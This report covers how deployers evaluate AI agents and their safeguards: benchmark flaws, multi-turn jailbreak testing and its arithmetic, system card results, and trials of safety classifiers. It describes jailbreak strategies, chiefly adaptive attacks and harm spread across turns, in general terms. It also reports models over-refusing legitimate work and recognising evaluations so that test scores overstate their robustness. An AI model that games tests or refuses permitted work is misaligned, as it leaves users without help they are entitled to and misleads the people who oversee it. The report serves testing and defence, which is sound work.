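Some tasks have no single right answer. Yano and colleagues repaired some in which the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key. On the six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in the original English version and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version.

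Princeton University's dashboard of agent reliability now bases its main results on a cleaned-up selection of the airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. The dashboard's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71.8% on that selection and 52.8% on the original 50 tasks. Some of the discarded tasks may have been hard as well as faulty, so the 19-point difference may not be entirely a correction. In December 2025, Princeton also removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

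Yano and colleagues found a scoring error too. When an agent sent an empty reply, the software treated it as a technical fault, retried up to three times and then left the run out of the average. Counting those runs as failures cut the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 93.3% to 28.7%. Strong models' scores changed little, and GLM-5.2 still scored 98.2% on the telecoms tasks, so the error doesn't explain why that test is saturated. But a company that chose a small, cheap model based on the uncorrected scores could have deployed an agent that often didn't reply to customers.

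Real company rules are also messier than those in the tests. Yao and colleagues deliberately made their policies and databases as simple as possible. The simulated bank is more complicated, but Shi and colleagues generated its documents from one consistent set of facts. Real manuals can be out of date or contradict each other, and an agent that does well in the simulated bank has had no practice at noticing these problems.

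Checking only the final database can miss a broken rule. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip that step and still pass, because the database looks the same either way. Opening another customer's record wouldn't show up either, since reading a record doesn't change it. A deployer that builds its own version of the test can also check the log of tool calls, for example to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity before opening an account and asked for confirmation before moving money.

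## Adversarial tests over many turns

The simulated customers in τ-bench want something the company's rules allow, such as a refund. An adversarial test replaces the customer with someone who wants something the model must not provide and who can keep trying after a refusal. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish results in their system cards. Buyers reading those results need to know how the tester counted, because the same conversations can produce very different rates.

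### The parts of a test

The tester needs a list of forbidden behaviours, an adversary, a judge, and limits on the number of turns in each conversation and the number of fresh conversations the adversary may start. The adversary can be a person or another model. The judge, usually a model, decides whether a reply shows one of the forbidden behaviours.

Take a bank that forbids its assistant to recommend individual shares. It writes 100 requests for share tips and lets an attacking model try each one in five separate conversations of ten turns. That makes 500 conversations and 5,000 replies. Suppose the assistant names a share to buy once in each of 30 conversations, and that those conversations involve 20 of the 100 requests. The bank could then report any of these rates:

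| What the bank counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 30 / 5,000 | 0.6% |
| Conversations | 30 / 500 | 6% |
| Requests that worked at least once in five tries | 20 / 100 | 20% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both strict and lenient scoring. In its multi-turn jailbreak evaluation, a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it never gives unsafe help in any of them. This is pass^k with an attacker in place of the customer. For simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. A model that wrote nineteen good replies and one harmful one would score 95% on this measure but fail the jailbreak evaluation.

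### What a published rate has to come with

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They found that organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and assumptions about the attacker's access, so they did not calculate an overall average and avoided comparing figures from papers whose protocols measured different things. They also did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the attempt budget or the judge was unclear. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongReject standardise parts of the process, but they found no single protocol that testers had applied consistently across frontier models.

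For each attack result, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, where the study gave them. For each defence, they recorded what it blocked and how much it reduced the model's usefulness. They want testers to set the number of attempts in advance and report the exact model version for each result.

Readers of a multi-turn result also need to know the turn limit, whether the adversary adapts to each reply, whether the rate counts replies, conversations or requests, and whether the developer's production safeguards were running. Without these details, rates of 6% from one company and 20% from another could describe equally robust models, as they do in the bank's table.

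Margins of error are often missing as well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How a 2% chance becomes 64%

The retry rule can matter more than anything else in the protocol. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

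1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 2% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

so the attacker will probably succeed. The odds pass even at the 35th attempt. To keep the risk over 50 attempts below 5%, the chance per attempt has to be about 0.1%, or one twentieth of the original 2%.

The calculation assumes that every forbidden request is equally hard to obtain. If some are easier than others, the same 2% average leads to a different result:

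| How the 2% average arises | Share of requests obtained within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request works 2% of the time | 64% |
| Half work 4% of the time and half never work | 44% |
| 2% of requests always work and the rest never do | 2% |

Blind repetition can therefore reach a success rate of at most 64% at this average. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, because the chance of success rises with each attempt. Testing each request only once can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to prefer results for several different numbers of attempts.

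The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time, a safe model will appear to give in to 64% of requests when each is tried 50 times. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three Claude models, sent every apparent success to a panel of five judge models and required at least four to agree. This removes many false alarms, but it can't recover harmful replies that the original check missed.

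### More turns or more tries

Multi-turn attacks generally succeed more often than single-message attacks. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, they succeeded two to ten times as often. This may be because a conversation can expose weaknesses that no single message can reach, or just because more turns give the attacker more tries.

Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts account for much of the gap in success rates between direct harmful requests and multi-turn attacks. *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, gives success rates of 4.3% for direct requests, 61.0% for single-turn attacks and 78.5% for multi-turn attacks. Most of the increase came without any extra turns. The 61.0% is not the chance that one message works, because Promptfoo counts whole attacks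 rather than individual attempts. Its 615 attacks involved 4,229 attempts. If each of the 210 direct requests took one attempt, the other 405 attacks averaged about ten each.

The remaining gap of 17.5 points is larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. The use of multiple turns still may not be the cause, because the single-turn and multi-turn attacks used different methods and perhaps different numbers of attempts.

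The best argument that multi-turn attacks exploit a distinct weakness is that they can spread harm over a conversation. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow, across several sessions or accounts. Repeating any one of those steps would not have the same effect. A filter that checks each message separately has this weakness by design, as NeuralTrust argued after testing GPT-5.

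Model rankings provide weaker evidence that extra turns do more than add tries. If extra turns only added tries, the model with the lowest attack success rate on single messages should also have the lowest rate over several turns, because the formula preserves the order. Conley and Chang found that the order changed when their attacks ran over several turns. Differences in request difficulty could also reorder the models, so this result is only suggestive.

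Tests without an attacker give conflicting results on whether a conversation's length alone makes a model more likely to break its rules. The decline in agents' compliance with "do not" rules over 16 turns suggests that it does, but in the test by Varshney and colleagues, a few permitted requests did not make GPT-4o less likely to follow company policies.

Feedback from the model may matter more than the number of turns or attempts. In the study of Claude models, adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies, accounted for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises almost never worked. An attacker can adapt within one long conversation or across many short ones. A fair experiment would give the same adversary the same number of messages in both formats, for instance 50 conversations of one message and five of ten, and let it see every reply. Longer conversations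 and repeated attempts probably both help attackers, but the published rates don't show how much each contributes.

The answer matters to a deployer because the remedies differ. Slowing down or suspending a user after repeated refusals reduces the number of tries, but it doesn't catch a conversation in which every message looks harmless, which has to be reviewed as a whole. OpenAI restricts or bans accounts that its systems flag for biological or cybersecurity risk. A company that serves many people through the API can attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one end user with less risk of disrupting the whole product.

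### GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and added results for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Its two jailbreak evaluations both target the model alone, with production safeguards off. One of them uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and the scores are the percentages that each model refused:

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
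|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The rise from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the progress. OpenAI had attacking models write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score low. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a prompt that works once, and FAR.AI probably had to get past OpenAI's production safeguards as well.

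The new models' scores are more informative, particularly because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, but they are still averages over single attempts. If Astra's 8.5% failure rate on cybersecurity prompts applied equally to every request, someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

The multi-turn evaluation counts repeated attempts. The attackers, which OpenAI derived from its internal red teaming, respond to the model's answers and change strategy as they go. The judge considers whether a reply could meaningfully help with the harmful request. OpenAI plots each model's success against the attacker's budget but states no percentages in the text. It reports that Astra did better than earlier models, and that Sol and Luna did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking.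 It regards this as promising evidence that the training generalises, because the attackers were quite different from those used in training.

Publishing a curve over several budgets is better practice than publishing a single rate. But OpenAI chose the attackers, the forbidden behaviours and the judge, and it compares the result with its own older models. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative on the protocol a developer says it used, but not as independent evidence that one company's model is safer than another's.

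Some of the robustness may also come from refusing too much. OpenAI acknowledges that Luna's higher scores may partly reflect a tendency to turn down legitimate requests. That might explain why Luna, the smaller model, beat Sol on the cybersecurity prompts. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 97.8% of harmless requests, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI reports that Astra made fewer unnecessary refusals overall.

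### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards

In a separate red-teaming programme, OpenAI's testers attacked Astra together with its safeguards. They retried known jailbreaks, varied them systematically and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmark. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

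Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguarded system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour the policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task well. The testers had better access than ordinary customers, including information about which safeguard layer had blocked them. This is a stronger result than a high refusal rate on a fixed list of requests, but it does not rule out every jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only a few requests might not have qualified.

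OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which one bad reply is rarely enough to cause. It writes that someone trying to misuse biology would probably need repeated, tailored help across many steps. Blocking help with most of those steps may therefore stop the attempt even if a few bad replies get through.

### The October and November updates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated 7 October, includes a new round of multi-turn jailbreak tests. Both models resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, according to Bao (鲍) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bao doesn't say whether production safeguards were on, but OpenAI had switched them off for the September version of this test.

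OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, relays OpenAI's statement that both models had lost some of their resistance to jailbreaks and that the company responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. The statement doesn't specify how large the regressions were or whether safeguards were on when OpenAI found them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the regressions plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

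A stricter refusal boundary makes a model turn down a wider range of requests. This can compensate for lower resistance to jailbreaks, but the model may also refuse more legitimate work near the boundary. A biotechnology company that moved to GPT-6.2 would want to check both its resistance to jailbreaks and how often it refuses legitimate work.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves more cautiously because it identifies a conversation as a test, its scores will overstate its resistance to attacks in real use. The effect on jailbreak tests is uncertain, because the attack itself might lead the model to identify a test, and a real attack would then have the same effect.

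### Outside tests of Claude

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covers Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to obtain 7,826 harmful outputs in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. All three models resisted most of the attacks, but the researchers conclude that more weaknesses remain than the overall rates suggest.

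The size of the test helps explain how both statements can be true. Attacks that obtained only 1% of the forbidden outputs would still yield 78 harmful ones, and an attacker needs only the one they want. The same panel of judges assessed all three models, so differences between the models are easier to interpret than differences between two companies' system cards.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

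SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a gap in one layer of GPT-6.2 Astra's protection before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model, some with the separate biological classifiers switched off. In one benchmark, an agent receives requests to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. A safe model should refuse these requests.

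| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Earlier models before release, such as GPT-6 Astra, classifiers off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three variants with production safeguards | 100% |

SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated variants on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. In some of the early failures, the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then kept helping. SecureBio counted this as a problem because the same help could apply to the dangerous version.

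The variants with production safeguards refused every request, so the results don't show that the public could have obtained this help. But a tester who had only those variants would have seen a 100% refusal rate each time and missed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared. SecureBio points out that attackers may get past classifiers and that OpenAI can disable them for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as an important protection.

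This test covers one benchmark in one subject, and it did not test multi-turn jailbreaks. It does show that a new version can lose a behaviour its predecessor had, and that the developer can restore it within a week once somebody notices. A deployer could not have inferred either change from GPT-6 Astra's scores.

SecureBio's earlier work on GPT-6 Astra suggests that stronger protection can make a model refuse more harmless requests. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory supplier might notice that increase, though most shops would not.

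New versions can arrive within weeks of each other. The first results for GPT-6 Luna appeared on 22 September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to the model dated 7 and 29 October. A company that tests its assistant once a quarter could miss both updates. Where the developer offers fixed versions, the company can stay on one until it has finished testing the next.

### The deployer's own forbidden behaviours

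Developers test whether a model will help with weapons, violence or hacking. A bank is more likely to worry about share tips, a shop about invented discounts, and both about disclosing one customer's details to another. Most of these behaviours are harmless in other settings, so the developer has no reason to train a model to refuse them everywhere. OpenAI's production monitors for severe misuse cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity content and would not flag a share tip. It therefore makes little difference to a bank that forbids share tips whether a published test was run with these monitors on.

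The most relevant figures in the cards measure whether users can override instructions from the system prompt or the developer. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of such attempts, and Bao gives 99.79% for Luna after the October update. These are averages per attempt. At Luna's rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent attempts is about 10%, compared with 0.5% at Astra's. A rule with many exceptions may also be easier to get around than the average instruction, so the bank still has to test its own rule.

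The consequences of a bad reply differ too. OpenAI can tolerate an occasional one if an attacker needs dozens to do harm. A shop loses money as soon as its assistant issues one refund that it shouldn't, and a bank may have to explain a screenshot of a single bad reply to its regulator. These companies should pay more attention to the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds than to the average success rate.

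To run such a test, the deployer can list the behaviours it forbids and write a yes-or-no question about each for a judge to answer, as Sirdeshmukh and colleagues did for MultiChallenge. The deployer should test the finished product, with its system prompt, tools and filters. If the assistant can take actions, the judge also needs the log of its tool calls.

If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 failed attacks, a rate of 3% remains possible, and at that rate 50 more attacks would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a success rate below about 0.1%, and to show this the deployer needs about 3,000 attacks that all fail. Testing at this scale is practical with an automated adversary, because Promptfoo's 4,229 attempts took about half an hour. The result still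 applies only to the kinds of attack that the adversary tried.

The same run should include ordinary customer questions that are close to the forbidden ones. A bank's assistant could pass the adversarial test by never recommending a share to buy, but still be unhelpful to customers because it also refuses to explain what a dividend is.

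## Trials of classifiers placed around the model

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that classifiers can block harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Classifiers can also block harmless customers by mistake, so a useful trial measures both effects.

### What a classifier reads

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant, "Should I buy shares in this company?" and the assistant replies, "Yes." The question is allowed, since the assistant could have declined to answer, and "yes" is harmless by itself. A classifier needs both to detect that the assistant has recommended a share. If the assistant listed three companies earlier, and the customer now asks which one it would pick and gets the reply "the second," the classifier also needs the list to identify the company.

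| What the classifier reads | When it can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The latest input | Before the model replies | An innocent question that gets a forbidden answer |
| The output as the model writes it | During the reply | An answer that means nothing without the question |
| The exchange (input and output together) | During the reply | Intent spread over earlier turns |
| The whole conversation | At every turn, or afterwards | Activity spread over several conversations or accounts |

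Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem of spread-out intent exactly. The conversation as a whole breaks a policy, but

*g*(turn) < *τ* for every turn, while *G*(turn, history) ≥ *θ* for at least one turn

Here *g* scores the risk of a turn by itself, *G* also takes earlier turns into account, and *τ* and *θ* are the thresholds for raising a flag. An assistant might disclose several facts about a person that are each harmless but together identify the person. No setting of *τ* solves this, because a threshold low enough to catch each fact would also flag ordinary conversations.

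Reading more text costs more. If each turn adds about *m* tokens, a classifier that reads only the newest turn processes *m* × *T* tokens over a conversation of *T* turns. One that rereads everything at every turn processes

*m* × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

For 20 turns, that is 210*m* instead of 20*m*, about ten times as much. Storing the results of earlier processing reduces the difference. Compressing the conversation first, as in *Defensive M2S* (2026), also reduces the amount to read, but may omit the detail that matters. A deployer could instead check each conversation once, after it ends. This takes much less computation, but the assistant may have issued the refund by then.

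### Constitutional Classifiers

Many later systems build on a design that Anthropic published in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. They built the classifiers in three steps:

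1. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for every category on the list.
2. Other software translated, reworded and disguised these examples, and generated new attacks, some of them over several turns.
3. The team trained one classifier to read inputs and another to read outputs, adding many harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn to leave them alone.

The output classifier predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the score gets too high. Chat products need this because they show text to the user as the model writes it and can't take it back.

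To test a first version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. Deployers should therefore test the installed system as well as the classifier.

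The first version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic trained an improved one and tested it with automated attacks. The protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that had not been part of the training, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. These are good results, but the skilled people who spent 3,000 hours attacking the system were testing the stricter first version, not the improved one.

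A deployer can use the same method for its own rules. A bank could list "naming a share to buy" as forbidden and "explaining what a dividend is" as permitted, then have a model write examples of each. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for avoiding excessive refusals.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks got past the original design because its two classifiers worked separately. Some requests looked harmless until the model began to answer, and some answers looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation.

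This took more compute, so they added a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anybody. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the protected model already produces internally while writing. It adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses the same kind of cascade and traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, where a lightweight first layer rejected most candidates. Deployers can build a cascade from ordinary classifiers, but they can't add a probe to a closed model because they have no access to its internal numbers.

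Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
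| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier does. If the original design still adds roughly 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the original design, luck would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. Together, the three newer systems allowed 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the original rate and harder to attribute to luck. However, the questions and prizes changed between rounds, and the systems didn't all protect the same model. Attackers spent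 an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new architecture. The 0.05% includes any requests the system was right to refuse, so it is an upper limit on false positives.

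### Classifiers that deployers can install

Anthropic doesn't sell its classifiers separately, but companies can choose from dozens of alternatives. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 of them from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells classifiers. They tested both specialised classifiers and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they simply instructed to judge the text.

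The better choice between specialised classifiers and general models depended on the task. The leading systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, and the typical specialised classifier was about five times as fast. General models recognised jailbreaks better on three of four datasets and raised fewer false alarms, but the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two specialised detectors were best at finding prompt injections. A year earlier, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had found in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that asking a general model whether a request was harmful worked much better than the specialised products then on sale. Those products, or their successors, have since caught up on ordinary harmful content.

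The comparison doesn't show how well any of these systems handles a long conversation, because Waibl and colleagues tested them only on single prompts and single exchanges. They also left out borderline cases, and the harmful-content tests included only 300 harmless examples. A classifier that flagged none of the 300 could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Mishra and colleagues tested two small open classifiers on 972 conversations of three turns each, 750 of them attacks written by people. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher risk score than a random harmless conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

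| Classifier | AUROC on human-written attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.997 |
| The researchers' own classifier | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.695 |

Both open classifiers had scored close to 1 on the researchers' artificial conversations, so that test did not predict how badly Llama Guard would do on attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard's result is impressive, but the attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, and a classifier might have relied partly on differences between the collections. In another dataset that Mishra and colleagues examined, every attack had three turns and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted turns would have scored 1.

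A larger version of Llama Guard also missed most multi-turn attacks. In *PsychoPass* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 24% of six-turn adversarial conversations, and 16% without the last turn. The much simpler statistical classifier proposed in that paper caught 72% of the six-turn attacks, but only 32% of its flags were correct.

False-positive rates vary even more, as *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports for conversations based on the EU's data-protection rules. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless conversations and LLM Guard flagged 78%, while the smaller version of ShieldGemma flagged none. A rate of zero may only mean that a classifier hardly ever flags anything. Most shops don't discuss data-protection law with customers, but a bank or an insurer might, and it should test a classifier on its own harmless conversations before using the classifier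 to block anyone.

### False alarms in a million conversations

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take a company with a million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

correct flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false flags = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

share of flags that are correct = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

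The classifier raises 10,940 flags, misses 50 malicious conversations, and is wrong about ten times for every time it is right. Catching every malicious conversation would barely help, since the share of correct flags would still be about 9%. Reducing false positives helps much more:

| Harmless conversations flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
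| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 950 | 66% |

How much the errors matter depends on what the company does with flagged conversations. Ending them all would turn away nearly 10,000 legitimate customers. Having an employee review each one for two minutes would take about 365 hours. The company could also send them to a second, more expensive classifier. If that classifier keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the false ones, about 900 correct and 1,000 false flags remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags are then correct, but the company catches only 90% of the malicious conversations.

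A published false-positive rate may also apply to single requests rather than whole conversations. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of requests refused. If every refusal were a mistake and they happened independently, a conversation of 20 requests would have about a 1% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, which is the rate in the first row of the table. False alarms probably cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects, though. Fewer customers would then see one, but a nurse asking about drug doses might see several.

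### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. Customers had been without it for 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

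According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. The company found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats that figure and Anthropic's statement that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

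The 99% figure applies only to the one technique Anthropic built the classifier to stop, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new jailbreak. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no rate. Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

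The boundary has moved several times since. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session with the next version. The page also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction comes from a new policy that lets users search for vulnerabilities, so the classifier didn't necessarily become that much more accurate.

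### When a model disappears or its safeguards change

A company that had built its assistant on Fable 5 got no notice before the suspension, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped as well. The company needed a second model it had already tested with its system prompt and tools, because instructions written for one model can work much worse with another. It also needed a way to continue ongoing conversations or pass them to staff.

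Changes to safeguards are less visible, because classifiers are separate from the model and can change while a deployer stays on a fixed version. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* dates that update to 6 August on its own platforms, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a time the same question to the same model may have had different results depending on the supplier. A company therefore needs to keep testing even if it never changes models.

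The software also has to handle refusals. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user sees a notice. In the API, this happens only if the deployer sets it up. Otherwise, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains, the refusal arrives as a successful response with a label that gives the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only for error codes could show the customer a blank message.

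Long conversations make refusals harder to escape. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a document the customer has never seen can cause a block. If the deployer switches the conversation to another model and later switches back, the block may return while the flagged material remains in the history. Deleting the material may fix this but can also remove something the model needs.

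When a request is diverted, a different model answers it, possibly less well. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing when its safeguards intervened. A shop's AI assistant would rarely trigger these safeguards, but for a chemicals supplier, the published score without interventions would be badly misleading.

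Deployers may not be able to see every restriction. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with some frontier language model development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Within days, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that hidden safeguards can be narrower because attackers can't probe them as easily. Even if that is true, a deployer can't tell a hidden restriction apart from a fault in its own product.

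In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests refused before the model had produced any output. By September, it was charging for them in three categories, including biology, to discourage people from probing the safeguards.

Inadequate classifiers can also delay a new model, so it is risky for a deployer to plan a product around an unreleased one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them.

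### Attackers who adapt

The main criticism of these trials is that defences tested on fixed attacks do worse against attackers who adapt. This criticism applies most strongly to the 95% block rate from 2025 and the 99% rate for Fable 5. It applies less to the red-teaming programmes, where people could change their approach after each refusal.

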